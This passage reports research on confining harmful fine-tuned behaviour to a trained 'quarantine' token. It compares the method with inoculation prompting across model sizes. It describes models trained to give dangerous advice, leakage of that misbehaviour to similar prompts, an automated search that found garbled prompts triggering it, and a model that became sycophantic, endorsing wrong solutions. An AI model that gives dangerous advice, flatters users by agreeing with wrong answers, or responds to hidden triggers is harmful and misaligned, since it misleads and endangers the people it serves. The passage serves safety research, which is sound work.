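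Results for other model sizes also suggest that the method is sensitive to changes in setup. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the documents did not work consistently. In the largest model, with 550 billion parameters, they clearly reduced misbehaviour on the broader tests but made little difference on questions like the training data. Harmless documents also worked about as well in that model as documents about misbehaviour. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the amount and type of documents for the 120-billion-parameter model, and those choices evidently did not transfer to the other sizes.

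### Plain instructions and stricter tokens

A simple instruction matched or beat the quarantine method in most comparisons. The model trained with it had no special midtraining. During the harmful fine-tuning, its system prompt was one of 64 versions of an instruction to give dangerous advice, and the researchers removed the instruction for the test. This model misbehaved less than every quarantine model on questions similar to the fine-tuning data, and about equally often on the broader tests. It kept the German and Shakespearean styles about as well as the quarantine models did, and it kept the capitals and verse better. O'Brien and colleagues accept that their method is at best a complement to inoculation prompting.

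That verdict applies only to the plain system prompt. The researchers tested the sandbox, simulation and quarantine prompts only on a quarantine model, and did not test the rival model with a prompt resembling its own instruction. The GPT-4.1 experiments suggest that such a prompt could have brought back the rival's behaviour too.

Africa and Holmes think that the quarantine token fell short because the behaviour was not bound to it, as happens when a model is fine-tuned under the label. That explanation fits poorly with the procedure, which did include fine-tuning under the token, and with the sharp rise in misbehaviour when the token returned. A better explanation may be that some of the misbehaviour became tied to the English text around the token. This happened in their own experiments when they surrounded a new token with an English sentence. The quarantine token always appeared inside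 an English sentence, and most of the 64 versions of that sentence included the words "You are an AI", which also open the plain test prompt.

Using the trained token alone as the system prompt confined the misbehaviour much more tightly. The researchers tried 21 other prompts on each model, including descriptions of the trait, malicious personas and look-alikes of the token. For advice on sports and finance, none raised the danger score more than 0.02 above the original model's. But an automated search with access to the models' internal numbers found prompts that triggered the misbehaviour in two of the three models, mostly by asking for bad advice in garbled language.

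A tight boundary around a label doesn't help if the model never tied the behaviour to that label. In another of Africa and Holmes's tasks, the training answers agreed with whatever solution the user proposed. Afterwards, the Qwen model endorsed 27.4% of wrong solutions when the label was absent, hardly fewer than the 29.8% for a model fine-tuned with no label. The model had become more agreeable in general. Similar words were not standing in for the token, because no typed prompt came close to reproducing the label's effect on the model's internal state. Africa and Holmes describe what leaks in such cases as learning that no label absorbed.

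The quarantine model may have leaked in both ways. The rise from 0.21 to 0.51 depended on a prompt, "quarantine mode", that resembled the label. The 0.21 appeared under the plainest prompt in the study, and probably came partly from harmful training that never became tied to the token.
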